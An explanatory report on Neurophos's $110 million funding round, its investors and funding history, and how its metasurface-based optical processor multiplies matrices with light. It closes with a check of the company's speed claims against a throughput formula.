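# Neurophos's $110 million funding round and its photonic AI chip

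## The $110 million round and the terms needed to judge it

Neurophos, a semiconductor company in Austin, Texas, is developing an artificial intelligence (AI) processor that uses light for most of its arithmetic. It calls the processor module an optical processing unit (OPU). On 22 January 2026, the company announced that it had raised $110 million to bring the first OPUs to market. It says they will deliver up to 100 times the performance and energy efficiency of today's leading chips. Neurophos had not shipped a product when Peddie described its plans in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*, and it expects its first systems around 2028.

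### The investors and the terms

Neurophos told Bloomberg News that Gates Frontier, Bill Gates's venture investment firm, led the round (Bloomberg Law, *Bill Gates’ Fund Leads $110 Million Funding in Chip Upstart*, 2026). The company's press release, published in full by Silicon Catalyst (2026), a chip incubator with Neurophos in its portfolio, also names M12 (Microsoft's venture fund), Carbon Direct Capital, Aramco Ventures (the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company), Bosch Ventures, Tectonic Ventures and Space Capital. A list at the end of the release adds two earlier backers, MetaVC Partners and Mana Ventures, along with Alumni Ventures, DNX Ventures, Gaingels, Geometry, Morgan Creek Capital and Silicon Catalyst Ventures. Verdict also lists Wonderstone Ventures, bringing the total to sixteen investors.

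The company plans to spend the money on OPU modules ready for data centers, a full software stack, and early hardware for developers, but it gave no breakdown. The software may prove as hard as the optics because customers need compilers and libraries that translate their existing models into instructions for an unfamiliar chip. xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026) describes software as the obstacle that defeats other makers of AI accelerators. Neurophos also said it would expand its Austin headquarters and open an engineering site in San Francisco, but the California office it announced in September is in Sunnyvale (Neurophos, 2026).

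A Series A is usually a start-up's first large sale of shares to professional investors, after a smaller "seed" round that pays for early development. The company doesn't have to repay the money, and the investors lose it if the company fails. Venture funds expect many of their investments to fail and rely on a few large successes to cover the losses. A fund can therefore reasonably back a chip it thinks probably won't work, if the potential payoff is big enough.

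Neurophos called the round "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more money than it had set out to raise. Deep Tech Week's *Neurophos* (2026), a profile on an event site, describes the round as three times oversubscribed. That ratio measures demand for the shares, and it can't be converted into a sum of money without the original target.

Neither the press release nor *Neurophos Secures $110 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Cooley, gives a valuation, which is the price of the whole company implied by the share price. Without one, it is hard to judge from the round how highly investors rate the technology. The $110 million would imply a valuation of $1.1 billion if it bought 10 percent of Neurophos, but $275 million if it bought 40 percent. The company also did not disclose whether the money arrives all at once or in installments that depend on technical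 milestones.

The amount has some support beyond the announcement. *Neurophos Inc*, a page on the aggregator Innolope, reports that the company filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 16 March 2026 showing $109,171,214 raised, which is within 1 percent of the announced sum. The date is a little odd, since companies file this notice within 15 days of the first sale and Neurophos had announced the round 53 days earlier.

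### From a Duke laboratory to the Series A

The technology comes out of research on metamaterials at Duke University. A metamaterial gets its unusual properties from its structure rather than its chemistry. Yole Group describes metamaterials as arrays of tiny devices that interact with incoming radiation. Duke's electrical and computer engineering department says on its *Metamaterials* page that its faculty demonstrated the first metamaterial with a negative refractive index, which bends waves the opposite way from glass, in 2000, and that one of its engineers invented an "invisibility cloak" in 2006. The cloak hid objects from microwaves, which have wavelengths of centimeters. Neurophos wants similar control over light with a wavelength of around a thousandth of a millimeter, so its structures have to be far smaller.

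David Smith, a professor in that department, leads Metacept, an incubator for metamaterials companies. Duke University (2018) lists it as a provider of design and engineering services for electromagnetic systems. Patrick Bowen, Neurophos's chief executive, earned a PhD at Duke and helped set up Metacept before founding Neurophos in 2020. The company names Andrew Traverso, another former Duke researcher, as the other founder. At the time of the seed round, GeekWire found that the company's website also listed Tom Driscoll, who had earlier founded the radar company Echodyne, as co-founder and chief technology officer. The 2026 releases do not mention Driscoll.

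MetaVC Partners, a venture fund that specializes in metamaterials, provided Neurophos's first money and gave it an exclusive license to use MetaVC's metamaterials patents and other intellectual property for optical computing. Bowen told GeekWire that the company had raised $1.8 million with MetaVC and another $1 million in convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares at a later round. During those years the team built a benchtop processor as a proof of concept. By the end of 2023, Bowen said, the architecture had changed so much that this device was "no longer relevant to what we're doing". He said the seed money would pay to "tape out" chips, which means sending a finished design to a factory.

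On 14 December 2023, Neurophos (2023) announced a $7.2 million seed round led by Gates Frontier, with MetaVC and Mana Ventures among the other investors. A version of the announcement on the site of Duke's technology-transfer office, Neurophos (2023), also lists AdAstral as an investor.

| Stage | Date | Amount | Lead or main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | 2020 to 2023 | $1.8 million, plus $1 million in convertible debt | MetaVC Partners |
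| Seed | December 2023 | $7.2 million | Gates Frontier |
| Series A | January 2026 | $110 million | Gates Frontier |

The seed round and the Series A add up to $117.2 million, and Neurophos reports total funding of $118 million. The pre-seed money probably explains the gap, but everything in the table adds up to $120 million. The $109.2 million from the securities filing, the $7.2 million seed round and MetaVC's $1.8 million come closer, at $118.2 million. Leaving out the convertible debt would make sense if it had turned into seed shares and so was already counted in the $7.2 million. This is a guess about the company's bookkeeping.

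The overlap among the backers matters more. MetaVC Partners' *Lighter, Cheaper, Faster* identifies Bill Gates as a limited partner in MetaVC, meaning that he supplies money to the fund without managing it. So Gates has had money behind Neurophos at every stage. Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, also backs MetaVC and advises Neurophos. He co-founded Intellectual Ventures, which xpu.pub calls a patent troll that also does research. Affiliates of Intellectual Ventures did some of the earlier work that Neurophos's technology builds on. Chris Alliegro, a managing partner at MetaVC, sits on the Neurophos board.

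Gates Frontier, which led the round, was already an investor. An existing backer knows a company better than a new investor does, but it also gains when a new round raises the value of its shares. Its lead is therefore fairly weak evidence of outside confidence. The participation of M12, Aramco Ventures and Bosch Ventures is better evidence, since none of them is among the named investors in the seed round.

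### What Microsoft has committed to

In Neurophos's press release, Marc Tremblay, a Microsoft corporate vice president who works on AI infrastructure, said that running modern AI takes "monumental amounts of power and compute" and that Neurophos is developing the sort of breakthrough Microsoft needs. Michael Stewart, a managing partner at M12, said in the same release that the team had gone from a working proof of concept to a realistic plan, on "a timeline we can underwrite and believe in". Tremblay mostly describes demand and mentions no test result or purchase. Stewart goes further by vouching for the schedule, but his fund owns part of the company.

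An investment by M12 is different from an order by Microsoft, which would normally commit Microsoft to a quantity, a price and a delivery date. Neurophos announced no such order with the round. In Microsoft's interview series *FYAI*, the head of M12, Michelle Gonzalez, said the fund typically backs 18 to 20 early-stage companies a year and mixes businesses close to market with longer bets. Gonzalez named Microsoft as a customer of one recent investment, a research platform called Outset, but described Neurophos's technology and hoped-for hundredfold gain without mentioning a customer. SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Neurophos gets $110M to replace electrons with photons* (2026) gives the strongest description of Microsoft's interest as a possible user, reporting that Microsoft is "actively exploring" the benefits of the OPUs.

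Other customers appear to be at a similar stage, based on the public record. The Deep Tech Week profile, which the site last indexed in August 2026, describes Neurophos as "engaged with the majority of hyperscalers" (the operators of the largest data centers) with "commercial negotiations underway". Those negotiations may not lead to purchases. The only named outside site belongs to Terakraft, a Norwegian data center operator with which Neurophos plans a pilot in 2027.

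Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that investors are putting huge sums into promising chip start-ups because they expect unprecedented demand for AI computing and Nvidia cannot meet it alone. His explanation does not depend on the merits of Neurophos's chip. On this view, the funding gives Neurophos a chance to show that it can make and run OPUs in commercial quantities.

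### The arithmetic in a neural network

Neurophos's claims for the OPU concern one kind of calculation. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Inference means using the trained network, as when a chatbot answers a question. Neurophos is building its chip for inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, so a processor can hold a block of them in place while many inputs pass through.

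Training and inference both rest on matrix multiplication, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* explains. A matrix is a grid of numbers and a vector is a list of them. To multiply a matrix by a vector, a processor takes each row of the matrix, multiplies its entries by the matching entries of the vector, and adds up the results. Take a matrix of weights with the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and an input vector (5, 6):

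- First row: 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28
- Second row: 1 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 29

The output is the vector (28, 29), which the network processes a little further and then uses as the input to its next matrix. Multiplying one matrix by another repeats this procedure with each column of the second matrix as the input vector.

Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total is one multiply-accumulate, or MAC. The industry counts each MAC as two operations, so the example takes four MACs, or eight operations. A matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*² MACs, or 2*n*² operations, for every input vector. Earlier photonic start-ups built arrays of around 64 by 64, according to xpu.pub, which is 8,192 operations per vector. Neurophos promises 1,024 by 1,024, which is about 2.1 million operations per vector, or 256 times as many.

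The speed of such an array follows directly:

operations per second = 2*n*² × input vectors per second

At one billion vectors per second, a 1,024-by-1,024 array would perform about 2.1 × 10^15 operations per second. Chip makers call 10^12 operations per second one TOPS (tera-operations per second) and 10^15 one POPS (peta-operations per second). At the seed round, Neurophos spoke of a roadmap to more than 1 million TOPS, which is 1,000 POPS, or one exa-operation per second; hence "exaflop-scale" in the headline of the 2026 release. FLOPS are operations per second on floating-point numbers. All of these are peak figures, which assume that every multiplier is always doing useful work. Real programs fall short of that, sometimes by a lot, because the data arrive late or the matrices do not fill the array.

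Energy efficiency is usually measured in operations per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as operations per joule. At one TOPS per watt, a chip uses a trillionth of a joule, or one picojoule, for each operation.

A speed rating also needs to include the number format. Digital chips store each value in a fixed number of bits, and four bits allow only 16 patterns. In INT4, an integer format, these usually represent the whole numbers from −8 to 7. FP4, a floating-point format, has values that are closer together near zero. In the common version they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. FP16 uses sixteen bits, which allow 65,536 patterns. Software multiplies each block of four-bit values by a shared scaling factor so that the weights fit the range, but it still has to round them. With a scaling factor of one, a weight of 2.4 becomes 2 in either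 four-bit format.

Shorter number formats need less circuitry and less data traffic, so the same chip has a higher rated speed at four bits than at sixteen. Peddie reports that Neurophos states its target speed for FP4 and INT4, which are both four-bit formats. The only fair comparison is therefore with a rival's four-bit speed.

### GPUs, photonics and converters

Most AI models now run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the same parallelism also suits matrix arithmetic. Nvidia is the leading supplier. Neurophos describes the OPU as a "drop-in replacement" for GPUs, meaning that a data center could install OPUs without changing much else.

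The alternative starts from silicon photonics, which uses the chip industry's methods to make optical components on silicon wafers. The most important component is the modulator, which uses an electrical signal to set the strength or phase of light. A modulator that lets through 40 percent of a beam in effect multiplies the beam's brightness by 0.4. A detector that collects several beams at once adds them up. Together, modulators and detectors perform the multiplications and additions of a MAC, with no transistor switching in between.

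Light is worse at almost everything else. Quanta Magazine points out that photons generally do not interact with one another, so one optical signal cannot easily control another the way one electrical signal controls another in a transistor. Ordinary electronics therefore do the rest of an optical processor's work. Size is also a problem. Bowen told GeekWire that today's modulators are "massive" and that Neurophos had used metamaterials to make them 8,000 times smaller. By 2026 the company put the figure at 10,000. Its design arranges more than a million of these modulators in a metasurface, a flat array whose elements are smaller than a wavelength and together control the light that strikes them.

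Since the electronics are digital and the light is analog, the chip has to convert every number between the two forms. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns a stored number into a voltage that can drive a modulator. After the optical computation, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures the signal from a detector and turns it back into bits. Both converters use energy, and noise in the signal limits how many levels an ADC can distinguish.

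Array size matters so much mainly because conversion uses energy. For each vector, an *n*-by-*n* array needs *n* conversions on the way in and *n* on the way out, and it performs *n*² MACs, or *n*/2 MACs per conversion. That is 32 for a 64-by-64 array and 512 for a 1,024-by-1,024 array. This is the basis for the company's 2023 statement that the energy efficiency of optical computing is proportional to array size. The relationship applies only to the energy used to convert inputs and outputs. The energy used by lasers, memory and the loading of new weights scales differently.

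Electricity limits data centers because the grid connection and the cooling system cap the number of chips that can run at once, however many the owner can afford. In February 2026, xpu.pub put the power draw of a current Nvidia GPU at 1.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the 72 GPUs in one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack need about 86 kilowatts, not counting the rack's other equipment. Better transistors used to cut the energy per logic operation sharply with each new generation of chips. By January 2023, according to Cartlidge in *Photonic Computing for Sale*, that energy was flat or falling only slightly.

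## How the Neurophos chip multiplies matrices with light

The optical core of an OPU holds one block of a model's weights, called a weight tile, and multiplies a stream of input vectors by it. The earlier example is small enough to follow through the light path by hand. It multiplies a matrix with the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) by the input vector (5, 6), and the answer should again be (28, 29).

### One multiplication, step by step

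An element of the array can dim a beam but not brighten it, so the electronics first scale every number to a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, a full-brightness beam of 1 milliwatt might represent an input of 10, and an element that passes all the light might represent a weight of 4.

1. Two DACs turn the inputs 5 and 6 into voltages. The voltages drive two fast modulators, which set one beam to 0.5 milliwatts and the other to 0.6.
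2. Lenses or mirrors spread each beam over one column of the array. A column here has two elements, so each element in the first column receives 0.25 milliwatts and each element in the second receives 0.3.
3. Each element passes on the fraction that represents its weight. The top row, set to 0.5 and 0.75, passes on 0.125 and 0.225 milliwatts. The bottom row, set to 0.25 and 1, passes on 0.0625 and 0.3.
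4. A detector at the end of each row collects all the light from that row, which comes to 0.35 milliwatts for the top row and 0.3625 for the bottom.
5. Two ADCs measure the detectors' signals, and the electronics multiply the readings by 80 to undo the scaling. The results are 28 and 29.

Neurophos's promised array would do this with 1,024 beams, 1,024 detectors and just over a million elements. It would need no extra steps, because all the products form as the light travels. But each element would receive less than a thousandth of its column's light, so each weight would contribute very little to a reading, and noise would matter more.

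### How light can represent a negative weight

Trained networks contain many negative weights, but an element cannot pass on a negative amount of light. If the 3 in the example becomes −3, the correct answer is (−8, 29).

One solution is to split the matrix into a positive part, with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 4), and a negative part, with the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). The positive part gives (10, 29) and the negative part gives (18, 0). The electronics subtract the second result from the first and get (−8, 29). This takes either twice as many elements or two passes through the same array.

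The alternative relies on light being a wave. Delaying a wave by half a wavelength turns its crests into troughs, which multiplies it by −1. An element that controls this delay, or phase, as well as the wave's strength can therefore represent −3 directly. If all the light comes from one laser, the waves from a row add up with their signs, and the top row gives 10 − 18 = −8. But the detector responds to power, which depends on the square of the wave's height, so −8 and 8 produce the same reading.

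A Neurophos patent application, *Self-Referencing Detection of Fields of 4-F Convolution Lens Systems* (2024), describes a way to recover the sign. The system sends a constant reference wave along with the signal and takes two readings, shifting the reference by half a wavelength in between. For a reference *r* and a signal *s*, the difference between the readings is:

(*r* + *s*)² − (*r* − *s*)² = 4*rs*

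With a reference of 10, the top row gives readings of 4 and 324. Their difference is −320, and dividing by 40 gives −8. The bottom row gives 1,521 and 361. Their difference is 1,160, and dividing by 40 gives 29.

The reference follows the same path as the signal because vibrations of a few nanometers would otherwise shift one relative to the other and corrupt the result. The method needs two readings for every answer, so if the chip takes them one after the other, it produces answers at half its detectors' rate. According to xpu.pub, Neurophos has withheld the details of its metasurface, and it is unclear whether the Tulkas T100, its first announced OPU, uses this method.

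### Interferometer meshes and Bowen's objections

Many earlier optical processors did this arithmetic with Mach-Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam between two paths, delay the light on one, and recombine the beams. With no delay, all the light leaves through one exit. A half-wavelength delay sends all of it to the other exit, and a quarter-wavelength delay divides it equally between the two.

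Each interferometer thus acts as an adjustable 2-by-2 matrix, and engineers connect many of them in a mesh to represent a larger matrix. The standard mesh for an arbitrary *n*-by-*n* matrix has *n*² interferometers, and light passes through about 2*n* of them in sequence. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a three-layer neural network on a single chip. It uses such an array of "programmable beamsplitters", which was first demonstrated in 2017. The chip also uses light for the steps between multiplications, though it diverts a little of it to photodiodes. Neurophos, by contrast, converts its signals back to digital form after every multiplication.

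In a 2024 interview with EE Times, Bowen argued that companies building optical processors from standard silicon photonics "were running toward a brick wall", mainly because the components are too large. An interferometer from a foundry's standard design library might measure 200 by 20 micrometers, or 4,000 square micrometers. A 64-by-64 mesh of these fits easily on a chip, at about 16 square millimeters, but a 1,024-by-1,024 mesh needs about 4,200 square millimeters, roughly five times the area of the largest chip that standard lithography can print in one piece.

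Small arrays also lose much of the benefit of holding weights in place. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a common size in smaller language models, has to be split into 16 tiles to fit a 1,024-by-1,024 array but 4,096 tiles to fit a 64-by-64 array. The processor has to store partial results between tiles and fetch them again. Bowen said this memory traffic kept earlier optical chips from beating digital ones.

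Bowen objects to the repeated scattering and absorption of light in a mesh. Each interferometer absorbs or scatters some of the light, and the scattered light can pass through other elements and mix their weights into the wrong results. This makes the output only approximately correct, which limits the array's size and precision. If each interferometer lost 1 percent of the light, about 28 percent would remain after the 128 in a row that a 64-by-64 mesh requires, and about a billionth would remain after the 2,048 in a 1,024-by-1,024 mesh. Real losses vary, but they compound in the same way.

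Uneven illumination is a related problem. A flat chip has to carry light from its source to every part of the array, and the elements at the far end tend to receive less. Two elements with the same weight then contribute different amounts to the result. The electronics can correct for this if the pattern is fixed, but they cannot recover a signal that is too weak to distinguish from noise.

These are reasonable objections to large meshes, though Bowen was talking about competitors and acknowledged "a lot of disagreement" over why they had failed or changed course. The objections still leave room for some uses of scattering. *Vector–matrix multiplication at the speed of light* describes a silicon slab 220 nanometers thick whose structure distributes light from the inputs to the outputs in proportions set by a chosen matrix. But that matrix is built into the slab, and a processor for language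 models has to keep loading new weights.

### How a resonator smaller than a wavelength modulates light

Neurophos replaces the interferometer with tiny resonators. A resonator responds strongly to waves near its natural frequency and weakly to others, as a tuning fork does with sound. A control signal shifts the resonator's natural frequency toward or away from the laser's fixed frequency, which changes how much light the resonator sends on. The 2024 patent application lists several ways to cause this shift, including changing the resonator's capacitance and rotating a liquid crystal.

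A single resonator cannot set the light's strength and phase independently. The application's solution is to represent a signed number as the difference between two settings of the same resonator. EE Times reports that the metasurface as a whole can control both.

A resonator's quality factor, *Q*, is its natural frequency divided by the width of the band to which it responds. A high *Q* means a narrow band. If *d* is the gap between the laser's frequency and the resonance, as a fraction of the resonance frequency, the strength of the response relative to its peak is approximately:

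response = 1 / (1 + (2*Qd*)²)

Micro-ring resonators, loops of silicon that some other optical chips use as modulators, often have a *Q* of around 10,000. Warming such a ring by one degree Celsius shifts its resonance by about 0.005 percent. The table compares the effect of that shift with that of a deliberate 0.1 percent shift, starting from the peak. The *Q* of 100 is only an illustration, since Neurophos's value is not public.

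| Shift in the resonance | Response at *Q* = 10,000 | Response at *Q* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (one degree of warming) | 50% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% (control signal) | 0.25% | 96% |

A single degree of warming halves the response of the high-*Q* device, which is why micro-rings need local heaters to keep them calibrated, as Bowen told EE Times. Temperature hardly affects the low-*Q* device, but neither does the control signal. Halving its output would take a shift of 0.5 percent, while an electrical signal usually produces a shift of less than 0.1 percent in plain silicon modulators.

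Bowen's answer is to group many low-*Q* resonators so that "collectively, they provide good dynamic range", meaning a wide span between the brightest and dimmest settings. This is plausible because light scattered from neighboring resonators interferes, and small changes in each can add up to a large change in the total. Measurements are needed to show whether the contrast is sufficient in practice, and EE Times gave no figures for it.

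A low *Q* also helps Neurophos by letting its resonators keep up with fast inputs. Light at these wavelengths has a frequency of about 200,000 GHz, so a resonator with a *Q* of 10,000 responds to a band only 20 GHz wide. It would blur together input vectors arriving tens of billions of times per second. With a *Q* of 100, the band is 2,000 GHz wide and the vectors stay distinct.

### The 2024 design

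The design that Bowen described in 2024 uses two kinds of optics. The metasurface stores the weights because its elements are densely packed but slow, switching at around 1 MHz, or once per microsecond. A silicon photonics chip sends in the input vectors because its modulators are very fast, though bulky, and can "whip through them at lightning speed", in Bowen's words.

The modulators' size matters less in this arrangement because the chip needs only one per input, not one per weight. The metasurface's slow switching also matters less, as long as many vectors use the same weights before it has to change. Engineers call this design compute-in-memory because the arithmetic happens where the weights are stored. Neurophos outlined the same combination in its 2023 funding announcement on Silicon Catalyst's site.

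A microsecond is slow for a chip but fast for this kind of device. The spatial light modulators in projectors do a similar job with pixels several micrometers across. According to EE Times, they take several milliseconds to switch and generally control either the light's strength or its phase, but not both. Bowen also stressed that the metasurface's resonators sit no more than half a wavelength apart. At that spacing, an array can in principle produce any pattern of light that travels away from it, without losing energy to unwanted beams.

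The package contains three chips, or dies, side by side on a shared base:

- The metasurface die holds the weights. An ordinary chip factory can make it with a 28-nanometer process or a newer one.
- The silicon photonics die turns input vectors into light, and it needs a specialist process.
- The digital control die contains fast memory (SRAM) and a vector processor for the steps between matrix multiplications, such as activation functions.

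Light travels from the silicon photonics die through open space, and mirrors reflect it onto the metasurface and back. Bowen conceded that this "sounds crazy", and EE Times called it "novel, to say the least". Projecting the light this way addresses the objections to meshes. Light arriving from above can cover the whole array evenly, and each ray meets the metasurface only once, so losses do not build up from one element to the next. Bowen said the method could evenly light an array several thousand elements on a side.

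It also requires the dies and mirrors to stay aligned to within a small fraction of an element's width while the package heats and cools, a mechanical problem that a flat chip does not have. Bowen said Neurophos had found "really good solutions" to the problems of free-space optics, including signal-to-noise ratio, but did not describe them to EE Times.

### What the 2026 design keeps

Neurophos's published patent applications mostly describe an older design. *Optoelectronic Computing Systems and Folded 4F Convolution Lenses* (2023) covers a processor for convolutional neural networks, which recognize images by sliding small patterns of weights across them. One metasurface displays the input image. A lens converts the image into its spatial frequencies, a second metasurface multiplies these by the weights, and another lens converts the result back into an image for the detectors.

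For convolutions, that method needs only about *N* adjustable elements for an input of *N* values. The weight matrices in a language model lack the repeating structure of convolutions, so each of their *N*² weights needs its own element. For a vector of 1,024 values, that means about a million elements instead of about a thousand. This difference probably explains why the company moved on from its benchtop processor. Bowen told GeekWire that the metasurface design was still relevant.

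Neurophos appears to have kept the folded light path from its 2023 application. In that design, the second metasurface reflects light back through the same lens, which halves the length of the system and puts the output next to the input. One of the lens layouts is still 128 millimeters long and has seven glass elements, so the company still had to make the system much smaller. In February 2026, xpu.pub summarized a Neurophos white paper that describes a similar arrangement at chip scale. Reflectors fold the path so that the inputs and outputs lie in the same plane, and the optics can sit on top of a chip. The white paper also describes a tunable metasurface, which Neurophos says contains only standard foundry materials. Xpu.pub guesses that these are the metals and insulators already found in ordinary chips, and that an electric field changes the insulator's optical properties.

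Other evidence from 2026 points to continuity. Two Neurophos job advertisements, *VP of Optics* (2026) from May and *Lead Silicon Photonics Engineer* (2026) from July, describe a combination of silicon photonics and "an active, programmable metasurface". In July the company also advertised for someone to lead its laser work, in *Director of Laser System Development* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Hod Finkelstein, listed silicon photonics, optics, lasers and high-speed mixed-signal circuits as areas of current work in a post quoted in *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026). A trademark application from January 2025, reproduced on GleanMark's *NEUROPHOS Trademark*, covers lenses and mirrors "for propagation of vector and matrix data", but this is weaker evidence because companies tend to list anything they might sell.

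In 2024 Neurophos was aiming for 8-bit precision, but it now rates the T100 at four bits. TechSpot reports that the first chip will have a single optical core of 1,000 by 1,000 elements, occupying about 25 square millimeters. It is less clear whether the design still uses three side-by-side dies, because the white paper allows for optics on top of a chip. The newest Neurophos application on TREA's *Patrick Bowen*, a list of Bowen's patents, came out in February 2024, too early to settle the question.

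### What runs at 56 GHz

TechSpot reports that the optical core operates at "around 56 gigahertz". Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors 10,000x smaller* gives the same figure as the speed of the whole OPU and compares it with the clock speeds of conventional processors. Neither article nor xpu.pub specifies what happens 56 billion times a second. The figure could be the vector rate, meaning the number of input vectors that pass through the core each second, or the speed at which the weights change.

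The 56 GHz figure much more likely refers to the vector rate. In Bowen's 2024 design, the weights changed at about 1 MHz, so changing them at 56 GHz would require a metasurface 56,000 times faster. The 2023 patent application also gives switching times in microseconds. Fast silicon photonics is already close to the speed needed for the vectors, since commercial optical links in data centers send more than 50 billion symbols per second through each modulator. The T100's rated speed also depends on a vector rate in the tens of gigahertz.

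The T100 also appears to lack the memory bandwidth to replace its weights 56 billion times a second. A tile of 1,024 by 1,024 four-bit weights takes up about half a megabyte, so replacing it that often would mean moving about 29 petabytes per second. Peddie puts the T100's memory bandwidth at 20 terabytes per second, nearly 1,500 times less, and no plausible amount of on-chip memory would make up the difference.

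Peddie's summary says that tunable metasurface modulators enable "50–56 GHz operation", which suggests that the metasurface itself may switch this fast. But the wording also fits a metasurface that only handles light carrying 56 billion vectors a second. *Reinventing Optical Computing* (Shah, 2026), a blog post from the chip-design software company Cadence, says that Neurophos simulates its devices with radio-frequency tools, but either reading would call for such tools.

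The 56 GHz figure is also lower than the clock speeds above 100 GHz that TechRadar's *US startup set to test new CPU* reported in 2025. The drop might reflect a more realistic choice of modulators and converters, or a different way of counting. For example, if the T100 takes two readings to recover the sign of each result, 56 GHz could be the rate of readings, and the chip would process vectors at 28 GHz.

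At a true vector rate of 56 GHz, each vector would last about 18 trillionths of a second, during which light travels 5.4 millimeters. A square core of 25 square millimeters is 5 millimeters wide, so the mirrors would have to keep the light paths through different parts of the array almost equal in length. Otherwise, light from one vector would reach the detectors together with light from the next.

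### Are the modulators 10,000 times smaller?

Neurophos's press release, published by Silicon Catalyst, claims "a 10,000x miniaturization over previous photonic elements" but doesn't specify which elements. The core's reported dimensions give a much smaller ratio when compared with the 200-by-20-micrometer interferometer that Bowen used as a benchmark in 2024. A million elements in 25 square millimeters leaves each a square 5 micrometers on a side, which is 1/160 of the interferometer's area.

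By 2026 Bowen was using a different benchmark. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware both quote a comment to The Register that the equivalent device from today's silicon photonics factories is about 2 millimeters long. Bowen gave no width in that comment, and the ratio depends heavily on it:

| Comparison device | Its area (µm²) | Area of the Neurophos element (µm²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interferometer, 200 × 20 µm | 4,000 | 25 | 160 |
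| 2 mm device, if 20 µm wide | 40,000 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 2 mm device, if 125 µm wide | 250,000 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Interferometer, 200 × 20 µm | 4,000 | 0.4 | 10,000 |

A 2-millimeter modulator can be 125 micrometers wide if that width includes its electrodes. But silicon modulators of that length are usually built to send data at tens of gigahertz, while the metasurface in Bowen's 2024 design only had to hold weights and change them at 1 MHz. Comparing their sizes would be misleading because the Neurophos element does not match the modulator's speed.

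The last row of the table suggests that both size claims may describe a single resonator, while each weight in the array uses a group of them. An element with an area of 0.4 square micrometers would be about 0.63 micrometers wide, close to half the wavelength of the 1.3-micrometer light common in silicon photonics. Bowen told EE Times that half-wavelength spacing was important. The earlier claim of "8,000 times smaller", measured against the same interferometer, gives an area of 0.5 square micrometers and a width of 0.71 micrometers. About 60 resonators of 0.4 square micrometers would fit into 25 square micrometers. This would be consistent with Bowen's account of combining many low-*Q* resonators, though the company has not confirmed it in these sources.

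The 25 square millimeters may also include more than the metasurface, such as wiring and control circuits, in which case the metasurface's elements are smaller than 25 square micrometers. daily.dev's *Optical metamaterials could boost AI data centers*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes the 1,000-by-1,000 array as fitting inside a 5-by-5-millimeter chip, but TechSpot gives the same area for the core alone.

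A 160-fold reduction in area is already enough to build a large array, because it shrinks a million weights from about 4,000 square millimeters of interferometers to 25 square millimeters. The input modulators would not shrink if they still use standard silicon photonics. A thousand of them, each 2 millimeters by 125 micrometers, would cover 250 square millimeters, ten times the reported area of the core. Neurophos would need more compact input modulators or a much larger photonics die beside the core.

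## Checking the speed and efficiency figures

Neurophos's published speeds range from 235 POPS for one chip to about 2,000 POPS for a server, and its claimed lead over Nvidia ranges from 10 to 100 times. A reader can check these figures in four steps:

1. Find the size of the array.
2. Multiply the number of elements by the vector rate to get MACs per second.
3. Count two operations for each MAC.
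4. Compare the result with a rival's rating in the same number format, and make sure both power figures cover the same equipment, such as a bare chip or a whole server.

### One array at 56 GHz

The first three steps are the throughput formula from earlier, with *f* for the vector rate:

operations per second = 2 × *N*² × *f*

If 56 GHz is the rate at which the array processes input vectors, as seems likely, one 1,024-by-1,024 array performs 2 × 1,024² × 56 billion operations per second, or 117 POPS.

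Neurophos's own throughput figures are two and four times what the formula gives for one array. TechCrunch's *From invisibility cloaks to AI chips* (2026) reports the company's claim that its chip runs at 56 GHz, peaks at 235 POPS and draws 675 watts. TechSpot and Peddie both give 470 POPS at one to two kilowatts for the T100.

The formula matches both ratings very closely. It gives 117.4 POPS before rounding, and doubling that twice gives 234.9 and 469.8. An array of exactly 1,000 by 1,000 would give 224 and 448. Neurophos therefore almost certainly calculated both ratings from a 1,024-by-1,024 array and a 56 GHz clock, then multiplied by two or four. A laboratory measurement would be unlikely to produce such exact multiples.

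### Where the extra factors could come from

Several changes would raise throughput without a larger array or a faster clock:

- **More arrays.** Two optical cores do twice the work of one.
- **More wavelengths.** Lasers of two colors can send two vectors through the same array at once, and filters separate the results before they reach the detectors.
- **Two polarizations.** Light can vibrate in two perpendicular directions, and each can carry its own vector. This gives a factor of two at most.
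- **Two vectors per clock cycle.** Many memory chips already transfer data twice per cycle. An optical input that did the same would have a vector rate of 112 billion per second.

Each doubling needs either twice as many modulators, detectors and converters or the same ones working twice as fast. TechSpot reports that converting between light and electronics uses most of the chip's energy, so these changes would increase speed much more than efficiency.

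Neither TechCrunch nor TechSpot explains which of them Neurophos means, but in 2025 TechRadar reported 234 POPS along with the clock speed above 100 GHz. One 1,024-by-1,024 array at 112 GHz would deliver 234.9 POPS. The quoted clock therefore seems to have halved by 2026 while the throughput stayed the same. Perhaps the company used to count vectors and now counts clock cycles, with two vectors in each. Or it may have slowed the inputs and made up the difference with a second wavelength or polarization.

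The increase from 235 to 470 POPS probably comes from a second core. TechSpot describes the T100 as a "dual-reticle" design, meaning it covers up to twice the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Two dies with one core each, at 235 POPS and 675 watts per die, would deliver 470 POPS at 1,350 watts, well within the quoted range of one to two kilowatts.

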